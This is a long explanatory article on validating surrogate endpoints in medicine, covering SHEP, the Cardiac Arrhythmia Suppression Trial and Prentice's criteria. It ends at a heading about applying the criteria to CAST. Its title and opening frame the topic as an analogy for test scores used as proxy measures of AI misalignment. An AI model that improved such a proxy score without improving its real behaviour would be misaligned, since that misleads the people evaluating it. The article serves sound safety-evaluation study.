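# Surrogate endpoint validation in medicine, its failures, and proxy measures of AI misalignment

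## What a surrogate endpoint is and why trials use one

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Cardiologists measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, oncologists measure tumours instead of waiting for deaths, and HIV specialists measure the amount of virus in the blood. Regulators have approved many drugs based on such measurements, and some later proved useless or deadly. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed ways to test a surrogate before anyone relies on it.

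Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, now rely on similar measurements. They change how they train a model, and if it behaves badly less often on a test, they count the change as a success. The test score stands in for the model's behaviour in the situations that matter, much as blood pressure stands in for stroke.

### A trial and its endpoints

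In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

*Prevention of stroke by antihypertensive drug treatment in older persons* (SHEP Cooperative Research Group, 1991) described a trial of this kind, the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program. The investigators screened 447,921 people aged 60 and over and randomised 4,736, all with a systolic pressure (the pressure as the heart contracts) of at least 160 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Half received a low dose of the diuretic chlorthalidone, with a second drug as the next step, and half received matching placebos. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received which. Over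 five years, systolic pressure averaged 143 mm Hg in the treated group and 155 mm Hg in the placebo group. In that time, 5.2% of the treated group had a stroke, compared with 8.2% of the placebo group.

An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to answer a trial's question. The definition covers what they measure, when, and with what instrument, according to the *Glossary* (2016) by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Stroke is the true endpoint in SHEP because it matters in itself. Blood pressure is the surrogate. Ellenberg (1993) pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering a raised blood pressure brings a person no immediate benefit and improves no bodily function. Statisticians write T for the true endpoint, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment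 a patient received. A treatment effect is the difference in an endpoint that Z causes between the randomised groups. In SHEP, the treatment effect on S was a fall of 12 mm Hg, and the effect on T was 3 fewer strokes per 100 people over five years.

Trials usually report effects on events as ratios. The risk ratio is the share of treated patients who have the event divided by the share of untreated patients who have it, here 5.2 / 8.2, or 0.63. The hazard ratio compares the two groups' event rates at each moment among patients who have not yet had an event. In SHEP it was 0.64. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. When the whole interval for a ratio lies below 1, luck alone is a poor explanation for the benefit.

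R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a line fitted against another quantity accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, plotted the reduction in strokes against the fall in systolic pressure across 17 trials. R² was 0.37 for strokes, but only 0.06 for deaths from any cause. The surrogate and the drugs were the same in both analyses, so whether blood pressure is a good surrogate depends on the outcome it is meant to predict.

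### Temple's definition and the three grades

The standard definition of a surrogate endpoint comes from Robert Temple of the FDA, and Fleming and DeMets (1996) quote it in full in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. Temple defines a surrogate as "a laboratory measurement or a physical sign" that trialists use as a substitute for a clinically meaningful endpoint, which "measures directly how a patient feels, functions or survives". He expects changes that a therapy induces in the surrogate to reflect changes in the meaningful endpoint. The definition therefore covers any measurement used in this role, whether or not that expectation is justified.

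Regulators sort surrogates by how well justified they are. In the working group's scheme, a *candidate* surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating. A surrogate *reasonably likely* to predict benefit has a strong rationale from biology, population studies or both, but too little clinical data to validate it. In the United States it can support accelerated approval, which requires a later trial to confirm that patients benefit. A *validated* surrogate has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval without a further trial of the true endpoint.

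FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes examples of the top two grades. Blood pressure supports ordinary approval of drugs for hypertension, whatever their mechanism, while clearing amyloid plaques from the brain supports only accelerated approval of antibodies for Alzheimer's disease. The agency says that it decides case by case, and that a surrogate suitable for one drug programme may be unsuitable for another in a different clinical setting.

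The top grade usually requires several randomised trials, since observational studies generally cannot validate a surrogate alone, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016). There is an exception for measurements that are directly in the path of the disease, or are the disease itself. In hepatitis C, regulators accept the absence of virus 12 weeks after treatment on the basis of observational cohorts, and doctors regard that result as a cure of the infection. *Biomarkers and Replacement Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Fleming, 2023) ranks outcome measures on four levels, from the true endpoint at the top to mere signs of biological activity at the bottom, and labels the level for validated surrogates "Rare".

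### What a surrogate saves

The attraction of surrogates is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a disease kills 4% of patients during a trial and a new drug would cut that to 3%. The investigators want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also want a two-sided 5% test, which accepts a 1-in-20 chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The usual approximate formula for the number of patients per group, as in *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, is

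n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% test and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.03, the two terms in the bracket are 0.509 and 0.219. The square of their sum is 0.530, and dividing by 0.01² gives about 5,300 patients per group, or 10,600 in all.

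Now suppose the investigators measure a continuous marker instead, and the drug shifts it by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely patients differ from one another). For two averages the formula is shorter:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. With d = 0.5 the answer is about 63 per group, the same figure that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives for an effect of that size. The trial has shrunk by a factor of 84.

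Most of the shrinkage comes from the rarity of deaths. Every patient has a blood pressure reading, but only three or four in a hundred die. In the units of the second formula, a fall in the death rate from 4% to 3% is a shift of about 0.054 standard deviations, roughly a ninth of the shift in the marker. The number of patients needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so an effect one-ninth as large requires more than eighty times as many patients.

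It is fair to compare a large effect on a marker with a small effect on deaths, because drugs do tend to move the marker more than the outcome. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, explain that many factors besides the treated one influence how a patient fares, which dilutes the effect. The two can be compared within a single trial, SHEP, where the first formula gives about 1,090 people per group, followed for five years, to detect the fall in strokes from 8.2% to 5.2%. For blood pressure, the marker, a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg is reasonable because Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, found that spread among participants in 48 trials. SHEP's fall of 12 mm Hg is then 0.6 standard deviations, which 44 people per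 group would be enough to detect.

Prevention trials, which enrol healthy people, are even larger. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride against prostate cancer that could have needed more than 50,000 men to show an effect on symptomatic disease or death. The investigators instead counted cancers found by biopsy, which cut the number of men needed by a factor of three.

By the same arithmetic, a trial just large enough to show an effect on the surrogate is usually far too small to reveal that the drug kills people. With 63 patients in a group and a 4% risk of death, investigators should expect two or three deaths. If the drug doubled the death rate, they would expect five, but they couldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

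Surrogates also save time. SHEP followed people for 4.5 years on average, whereas a fall in blood pressure shows up within weeks. Hepatitis C can take decades to cause liver failure or death, so a drug tested on those endpoints would be obsolete by the time the trial ended. For some new drugs, a trial of the true endpoint is nearly impossible. The working group gives the example of new drugs in established classes, such as those for hypertension. Giving half the patients a placebo would be unethical when good treatments exist, and a trial to show that the new drug prevents as many strokes as the old one would be very long and expensive.

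In cancer trials, surrogates often save less time. Many use progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, in place of overall survival. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites a retrospective analysis in which this saved a median of about 11 months. That matters to a patient with advanced cancer and no other treatment, but it is short enough to question, for any particular drug, whether using the surrogate was worth the loss of certainty.

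### A correlate predicts patients, a surrogate predicts treatments

Everything above assumes that a change in the marker predicts what will happen to the patient. The usual evidence for this is a correlation, and correlations are easy to find. Lewington, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Age-specific relevance of usual blood pressure to vascular mortality*, pooled 61 studies that had followed a million adults. Between the ages of 40 and 69, a systolic pressure 20 mm Hg higher was associated with more than twice the rate of death from stroke. Blood pressure is therefore a correlate of stroke, and a doctor who knows a patient's pressure can better predict whether that patient will do badly.

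A trial, however, has to show what happens to patients when a drug changes the marker. Most of the people with low blood pressure in those 61 studies did not have it because of the drug under test. They may have differed from the others in diet, income, or the health of their kidneys and arteries, and a drug that lowers blood pressure would not necessarily change any of these. A marker that predicts which patients do badly is a correlate, and it can serve as a surrogate only if it predicts what a treatment will do to patients.

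Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," a line the field still repeats. The working group calls correlation across patients necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate. Its example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs that suppressed a strong predictor of sudden death increased mortality.

Fleming's lecture describes a trial in which the two kinds of prediction differed. Patients with end-stage kidney disease are often anaemic, and doctors track the anaemia with the haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. Among the patients in this trial, a haematocrit 10 points higher went with a 30% lower risk of death. The investigators had randomised them to a standard dose of a drug that stimulates red-cell production, with a target haematocrit of 30%, or to a high dose with a target of 42%. The high dose raised the haematocrit,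 but 195 of the 618 patients on it died, against 160 of the 615 on the standard dose. The relative risk of death or heart attack was 1.30, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.79, so the figures do not quite establish harm, but they give no support to the benefit that the correlation suggested.

In the same comparison for blood pressure, drugs reduced the risk of stroke by about as much as the correlation implied. Adler and colleagues pooled data from 344,716 participants and found that each 5 mm Hg of drug-induced reduction cut the risk by 13%. In the observational studies, a 20 mm Hg difference went with a twofold difference in risk, which implies a risk about 16% lower for 5 mm Hg. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one set of studies counted fatal strokes and the other counted all strokes.

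That evidence took a long time to arrive. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, the drugs in SHEP, but warned that it could mislead for newer classes such as calcium channel blockers, which might do harm through some other mechanism. Doctors were prescribing those newer drugs widely, although no completed trial had tested whether they prevented heart attacks or strokes in people with hypertension but no heart disease. By 2005, when an FDA advisory committee considered the question, trials with more than 500,000 patients had covered five drug classes, including calcium channel blockers. Fleming now lists blood pressure as one of his two examples of a validated surrogate. The correlation between blood pressure and stroke had been well known throughout, but by 2005 many more trials had measured both endpoints under different treatments.

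To validate a surrogate, statisticians can first test within one trial whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate (S) accounts for its whole effect on the true endpoint (T). They can then check across many trials whether larger effects on S go with larger effects on T. Neither analysis rules out harm from a new drug through a mechanism the earlier drugs lacked, so someone who understands the disease and the drug has to check the causal reasoning. Only then can a regulator decide whether the surrogate is good enough for its intended use. Researchers can validate a measure of AI misalignment in the same steps, with AI models in place of patients and changes in training in place of drugs.

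## The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

High blood pressure is correlated with stroke, and trials eventually confirmed that lowering it reduces the risk. Cardiologists expected a similar benefit from suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) proved them wrong.

### Why doctors suppressed the beats

A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, kills part of the heart muscle. Many survivors then have ventricular premature beats, which are contractions that start too early in one of the ventricles, the heart's two lower chambers. Patients often don't notice these beats, but Fleming and DeMets put the risk of cardiac death at almost four times as high in people who have them. A causal link was plausible, since a premature beat might trigger a fast, disorganised ventricular rhythm that pumps no blood and often leads to sudden death.

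Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats very well. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) explains that the FDA also allowed them for less severe arrhythmias with symptoms, if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the drugs' known tendency to make some arrhythmias worse. A third drug, moricizine, was still investigational in the United States. The manufacturers promoted encainide and flecainide heavily, with advertisements that played down the risk of worsening arrhythmias. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

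Nobody had shown that the drugs helped these patients live longer. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that the first systematic review of trials of such drugs, in 1983, found no evidence that they reduced deaths. There had not been much sign of danger either. A pilot study of about 500 patients confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats and revealed no major toxicity. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, reported that the manufacturers' records on more than 3,000 patients gave no indication of the harm the trial later found.

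### A design that favoured the drugs

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored CAST, and 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and a portable recorder showed at least six ventricular premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figure of six, although Fleming and DeMets later gave it as ten. Patients' hearts also had to have lost some pumping strength, measured by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out. The upper limit was 55% for patients within 90 days of their heart attack and 40% for the rest. The average patient was 61, with an ejection fraction of 40%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

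In a run-in period before randomisation, patients took the drugs openly, one after another in random order, until their doctors found one that cut the premature beats by at least 80%. Of the 2,309 patients who had entered by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) had responded. The investigators then randomised each responder to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.

The trial's selection of patients strongly favoured the drugs. It randomised only patients in whom the drug had already improved the surrogate. Doctors had screened out anyone whose arrhythmia got worse on the drugs or who could not tolerate them, and patients who died during the run-in were never randomised.

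The run-in also shows how easily a doctor could have come to believe in these drugs. Among patients recruited for CAST and its sequel, those whose arrhythmias were easy to suppress had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose arrhythmias were hard to suppress. The difference was still 34% after adjusting for age, heart function and other factors. A doctor who compared patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would have concluded that suppression saved lives, but the patients who responded may just have had healthier hearts.

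The trial's statistical plan also reflected the conventional wisdom that the drugs would help. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman recount that the investigators wanted to randomise 4,400 patients, enough for 90% power to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths with a one-sided 5% test. Such a test puts the whole allowance for error on the side of benefit. Researchers can therefore conclude that a drug works on weaker evidence than a two-sided 5% test would require, but they have no threshold for concluding that it does harm. DeMets and Friedman explain that the investigators chose this test because they did not aim to prove harm, and no monitoring board was likely to let a trial run long enough to prove it.

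### What the monitoring board saw

An independent monitoring board reviewed CAST's results while the trial was running. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the board lowered the accepted chance of a false claim of benefit from 5% to 2.5%. This held CAST to the same standard of evidence as a two-sided trial but reduced its power to about 85%. The board also added an advisory boundary for harm, a shortfall in survival large enough that members should consider stopping the trial. They did not expect to need it.

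The trial's data and safety monitoring board saw its first results in September 1988, when the investigators had randomised 1,147 patients. To stay objective, the members had asked for tables that labelled the groups only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". Three of the 576 patients on Drug X, the placebo, had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 on Drug Y, the active treatment. Since these 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the members expected by the end of the trial, they made no recommendation and did not ask which group was which.

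By late January 1989 the gap had widened, and the trial's coordinating centre alerted the NHLBI. On a conference call on 2 March, the board learned which group was which. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search of the clinics for unreported deaths, in case an error explained the difference. The difference remained after these checks. When the board met on 16 and 17 April, the results for the three drugs combined had crossed the boundary for harm, and members recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then, CAST had recorded about 15% of the events its designers had planned for.

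The September figures were a weak basis for stopping the trial because the clinics had not yet reported all their deaths. The reported count, 3 deaths against 19, would have crossed the boundary, but the complete count for that date, 10 against 22, would not have. In a simple comparison of the two proportions, the difference shrinks from about 3.5 standard errors to about 2.2. If the board had stopped the trial on the first figures, the evidence would have weakened as the missing reports arrived, and doctors who already believed in the drugs might well have kept prescribing them.

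### The counts

Published accounts of CAST quote either the preliminary or the final figures, often without saying which. The board acted on the preliminary figures. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) published the final figures in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, after late records had come in.

| Event | Preliminary, drug (730 patients) | Preliminary, placebo (725) | Final, drug (755) | Final, placebo (743) |
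|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest | 33 | 9 | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac death or arrest | not reported | not reported | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac death | not reported | not reported | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 56 | 22 | 63 | 26 |

In the final figures, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The risk ratio is 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.7. The difference of 4.8 percentage points means the drugs caused one extra death for about every 21 patients treated over an average of ten months, with a confidence interval of about 14 to 40 patients. The risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, which the drugs should have prevented, was 5.7% on the drugs and 2.2% on placebo.

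Eight of these 89 events, seven on drug and one on placebo, were cardiac arrests in which the patient was resuscitated, according to the detailed table that DeMets and Friedman reprint. Most summaries, including Journal Watch (1991), call all 89 deaths. In fact 56 patients died on the drugs and 25 on placebo, a risk ratio of 2.2 and one extra death for about every 25 patients. The conclusion is the same, but these smaller figures are the right ones for comparing CAST with a trial that counted only deaths.

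The placebo group made it possible to detect the excess deaths on the drugs. The manufacturers had records of four times as many patients as CAST had on the two drugs, but when a heart-attack survivor dies suddenly, the death itself doesn't show whether a drug caused it. Doctors also expected such patients to do badly. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports one-year mortality of 3.9% on placebo, which was low compared with earlier studies. Pratt and Moye noted that arrhythmic deaths on placebo were about as rare as in earlier trials of survivors without ventricular arrhythmia. Without randomised controls, doctors could have attributed the death rate on the drugs to the patients' existing heart damage.

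### The sequel with moricizine

Moricizine had suppressed the beats less well than the other two drugs, so by April 1989 few patients were taking it. Their results slightly favoured the drug, and the investigators continued the trial with moricizine alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), an article on the two trials, describes how the investigators tried to recruit higher-risk patients, who might benefit more. They enrolled people 4 to 90 days after a heart attack, with an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and allowed a higher dose.

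The investigators also randomised patients to moricizine or placebo during CAST-II's two-week run-in. In CAST, everyone had taken an active drug during the run-in, so although the death rate had looked higher than expected, there was no placebo group to compare it with. By the final count, 17 patients on moricizine had died suddenly during the CAST-II run-in, against 3 on placebo. In the long-term phase there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The board recommended stopping the trial in July 1991, when the chance of ever showing a benefit had fallen below 10%.

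With the original open run-in, the investigators could not have measured that early excess of deaths. The patients whom moricizine killed in the first fortnight would have died before randomisation and been missing from the comparison, and the investigators would have reported that the drug made no clear difference to survival. The figures for encainide and flecainide may understate the harm for the same reason, since CAST counted only what happened after randomisation.

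### How the drugs killed

Randomisation established that encainide and flecainide caused the extra deaths, but not how, and in 1991 the investigators wrote that the mechanism remained unknown. Cardiologists have since settled on a leading explanation, based on animal experiments and comparisons between subgroups of CAST patients.

Flecainide blocks the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, which slows the electrical impulse that makes the muscle contract. The impulse still spreads evenly through healthy muscle, but conduction is already slow and patchy in muscle that is short of blood (ischaemic). If a drug slows it further, the impulse can stall in one place, travel round by another path and return to excite tissue that has just recovered. The impulse then circles, and the ventricles can race or stop pumping. A drug can therefore suppress stray beats while making any that still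 occur more likely to start a fatal rhythm.

Experiments in dogs support this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, compares dogs with acute ischaemia, in which researchers had briefly blocked a coronary artery, with dogs recovering from an earlier blockage. In the dogs with acute ischaemia, the concentration of flecainide that produced half the maximum rate of new arrhythmias was 0.75 micromoles per litre, within the range of 0.5 to 1.7 that doctors aim for in patients. In the recovering dogs it was 17, more than twenty times higher. The arrhythmia during acute ischaemia was generally ventricular fibrillation, a disorganised rhythm that kills within minutes.

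The evidence from CAST is less direct. Some heart attacks leave no deep "Q wave" on the electrocardiogram, and these often leave more living muscle at risk of further ischaemia. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (1991) reports that, late after the heart attack, the drugs raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest much more in these patients. Pratt and Moye found that the excess deaths were spread over the whole follow-up, which surprised doctors who thought of drug-induced arrhythmia as an early reaction. This timing also fits the idea that the drugs were dangerous mainly during new episodes of ischaemia, since deaths would then occur whenever such episodes did. However, the Q-wave result is a subgroup finding from a trial with 89 events, and nobody recorded the blood supply to the heart when each patient collapsed.

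Ischaemia may also explain why more patients on the drugs died of a heart attack with shock, in which the heart can no longer maintain the circulation. There were 11 such deaths on the drugs and 3 on placebo, although the two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal heart attacks, fainting episodes and cases of heart failure. Flecainide weakens the heart's contraction, so patients on it may have been less able to survive a heart attack they would have had anyway. This is plausible, but 11 deaths against 3 is weak evidence for a separate mechanism. The explanation may be different again for moricizine, which did its harm within two weeks.

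### How many people the drugs killed

The best-known estimate of deaths from these drugs comes from Thomas Moore, whose book *Deadly Medicine* accused the FDA of approving them on inadequate evidence. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997), which was written to test the estimate, quotes Moore as claiming that "more than 50,000 persons died from taking antiarrhythmic drugs" over the two years in which CAST was enrolling. Later retellings give a higher figure. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of American deaths a year, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War, which would put it above about 47,000 a year.

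CAST provides a rough check on Moore's claim. If 200,000 people took the drugs continuously and had the same excess risk as the trial's patients, 4.8 percentage points over ten months, the drugs would have killed about 11,600 people a year. The confidence interval alone gives a range of about 6,000 to 17,000. Moore's figure works out at 25,000 a year, which for 200,000 users would be an extra risk of 12.5 percentage points a year, more than double the rate CAST measured. His claim covers antiarrhythmic drugs in general, so it may include many people on older drugs that CAST did not test. Encainide and flecainide alone would have had to kill nearly one in four users every year for the Vietnam comparison to hold.

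Even 11,600 is probably too high, because it assumes that every user faced the same risk as a CAST patient. Maloney noted that doctors also prescribed the drugs widely for harmless premature beats and for arrhythmias of the upper chambers, presumably often to people who had never had a heart attack. If a quarter of users resembled the trial's patients and the others ran no extra risk, the drugs would have caused about 2,900 deaths a year. No good source supports the figure of a quarter, which only illustrates how much the total depends on who was taking the drugs. Other errors make the estimate too low, since ordinary patients had no run-in to screen out those who reacted badly, and CAST did not count deaths in the first weeks.

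Anderson and colleagues instead looked for the deaths in national statistics. The age-adjusted rate of coronary death fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 in 1985, before flecainide reached the market, to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after sales of the two drugs had dropped by 75%. They fitted a straight line to the rates from 1982 to 1991 and found no rise above it while the drugs were widely used. They concluded that they could easily rule out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

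This is good evidence against the largest claimed death tolls, but it does not show that the drugs were harmless. A toll of 2,900 a year would fall below the range tested. The method also detects only changes in the national death rate. Total sales of this broad class of antiarrhythmic drugs did not grow when encainide and flecainide arrived, so the new drugs must largely have replaced older ones, whose effect on survival no comparable trial had tested. If the older drugs were killing people too, switching patients to the new ones would barely change the national rate. A toll in the thousands is compatible with both CAST and the death statistics, and nobody has the prescribing records needed to narrow the estimate much further.

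### What the trial refuted

CAST refuted the claim that suppressing premature beats with encainide or flecainide makes death less likely in people who have had a heart attack and have few or no symptoms. CAST-II refuted the hope that moricizine would do better. The Prentice criteria require a surrogate to account for a treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint. Suppression fails these criteria for all three drugs because it accounted for none of the harm they caused.

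The trial did not refute the correlation between premature beats and death, since the beats can be a sign of a damaged heart even if suppressing them with a sodium-channel blocker does not repair it. CAST also did not show that suppression is itself harmful, because the drugs acted on the whole heart and may have killed patients through an unrelated effect. Maloney pointed out that beta blockers, by contrast, had improved survival in people with ventricular arrhythmias after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to how many beats they suppressed.

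CAST also did not cover patients whose arrhythmia was itself an immediate threat to life, and in 1989 the FDA kept the drugs approved for that use. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that Jeremy Ruskin, a cardiologist on the monitoring board, had warned in an editorial that stopping the drugs could be dangerous for people with sustained ventricular arrhythmias who had done well on them for a long time.

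Cardiologists still disagree about how widely the result applies. Encainide is no longer on the market. Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, in people with otherwise normal hearts, but guidelines written since CAST advise against it in most kinds of structural heart disease. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) that this advice goes well beyond the evidence. Nearly four in five CAST patients had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Patients with stable, treated coronary disease today may face a much smaller risk.

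The evidence for that view is weaker than the evidence from CAST. In one comparison that Karakasis and colleagues describe, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease taking flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of matched patients taking another class of antiarrhythmic drug. In another, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did markedly worse on flecainide or closely related drugs than on sotalol. Doctors chose the drug in both studies, and since CAST they have had good reason to reserve flecainide for their healthier patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) also favours wider use, but calls for randomised trials before guidelines change.

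## Testing a surrogate within one trial

Before CAST, the working definitions of a surrogate required little more than a marker that correlated well with the outcome, usually with a biological reason for the correlation. Premature beats met those definitions. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a much stricter definition in the same month that CAST's monitoring board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

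### Prentice's definition and the four criteria

A trial tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference to an endpoint. Prentice defined a surrogate as a variable for which a test of that assumption is also a valid test of the same assumption about the true endpoint. In symbols,

f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T)

where f is a probability distribution, the bar means "given", and the double arrow means that each side holds exactly when the other does. If a drug leaves the surrogate unchanged, it must leave the true endpoint unchanged, and if it changes one it must change the other. The definition covers only whether there is an effect. Prentice considered asking for a link between the sizes of the two effects, but judged a yes-or-no link much easier to apply.

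A single trial cannot confirm the definition directly, because it supplies only one pair of results. Even in a large set of trials, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, point out, the two tests would sometimes disagree by chance. Statisticians therefore check conditions that together imply the definition. Prentice gave two conditions and a restriction, which Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out as four criteria:

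1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment says nothing more about the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

Buyse and Molenberghs tried the criteria on a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which people gradually lose their sight. The true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after one year, and the surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon made both the surrogate (P = 0.018) and the true endpoint (P = 0.026) more likely. Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months were also far more likely to have lost at least three at one year (P < 0.001).

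Checking the fourth criterion means comparing patients who had the same surrogate result. The table shows how many had lost at least three lines after a year.

| Patients | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Lost fewer than two lines by six months | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Lost two lines or more by six months | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

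The treatments differ by 16 percentage points overall, but when patients are grouped by their six-month result, the difference is only 9 points in one group and 2 points in the other. After adjustment for the surrogate, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34).

The fourth criterion, often called full capture, does most of the work. Suppose it holds and the surrogate has only two values, good and bad. Patients with a bad result then have the same risk whichever treatment they took, and so do patients with a good result. The treatment can change the overall risk only by moving patients from one category to the other, so

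effect on T = (risk with bad S − risk with good S) × effect on S

If the treatment does not change the surrogate, the right-hand side is zero and the outcome does not change. If the treatment changes a surrogate that predicts the outcome, neither factor is zero and the outcome must change too. Together, these two results are Prentice's definition. In the eye trial, the overall risk was 80% with a bad surrogate result and 17% with a good one, and interferon raised the share of bad results by 17 percentage points. If the surrogate fully captured the treatment's effect, interferon would raise the risk by about 11 points, but the investigators observed 16. The difference may be due to chance, or interferon may have harmed some patients' sight in ways that the six-month reading missed.

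### Advanced breast cancer as a surrogate

Prentice used breast cancer screening as his example. A screening trial takes many years to show an effect on deaths, and some of his colleagues were studying whether researchers could count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. "Advanced" might mean a tumour at least 2 centimetres across that had spread to some lymph nodes.

For full capture, the definition of "advanced" must then meet two conditions. Among women not diagnosed with an advanced cancer, those invited to screening and those not invited must die of breast cancer at the same rate, so the category has to be broad enough that any cancer left out of it carries very little risk. The two groups must also have the same death rate among women diagnosed with an advanced cancer, which requires a narrow category. If the category includes a wide range of tumours, screening might find the less dangerous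 ones in that range, and the screened women would die at a lower rate than the other women in the category.

The two demands conflict, and there may be no cut-off that satisfies both. Researchers with data on diagnoses and deaths can test a proposed cut-off. They estimate the effect of screening separately in women with and without advanced cancer, then check whether each estimate is compatible with zero. Prentice thought they would usually need a biological argument as well.

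The same reasoning explains why he tied a surrogate to particular treatments. A surrogate fails to capture a treatment's full effect whenever the treatment can also affect the true endpoint in ways that don't involve the surrogate, and these ways differ between treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of antihypertensive drugs, but a drug that lowers cholesterol could prevent heart attacks without changing blood pressure. Smoking history could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes, but would be useless in a trial of a preventive drug. In cancer treatment, tumour shrinkage captures the effect on survival only if no treatment in the comparison has life-threatening side effects that the others lack.

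Prentice accepted that evidence for a surrogate might carry over to closely related treatments, such as other schedules of mammography. But he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints, because a surrogate must have the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment compared. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between the two groups did not produce the expected difference in coronary deaths. One possible reason is that years of high blood pressure do damage that a later reduction does not fully repair. A treated patient with a normal reading would then be at higher risk than someone whose pressure had always been normal.

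### The criteria applied to CAST

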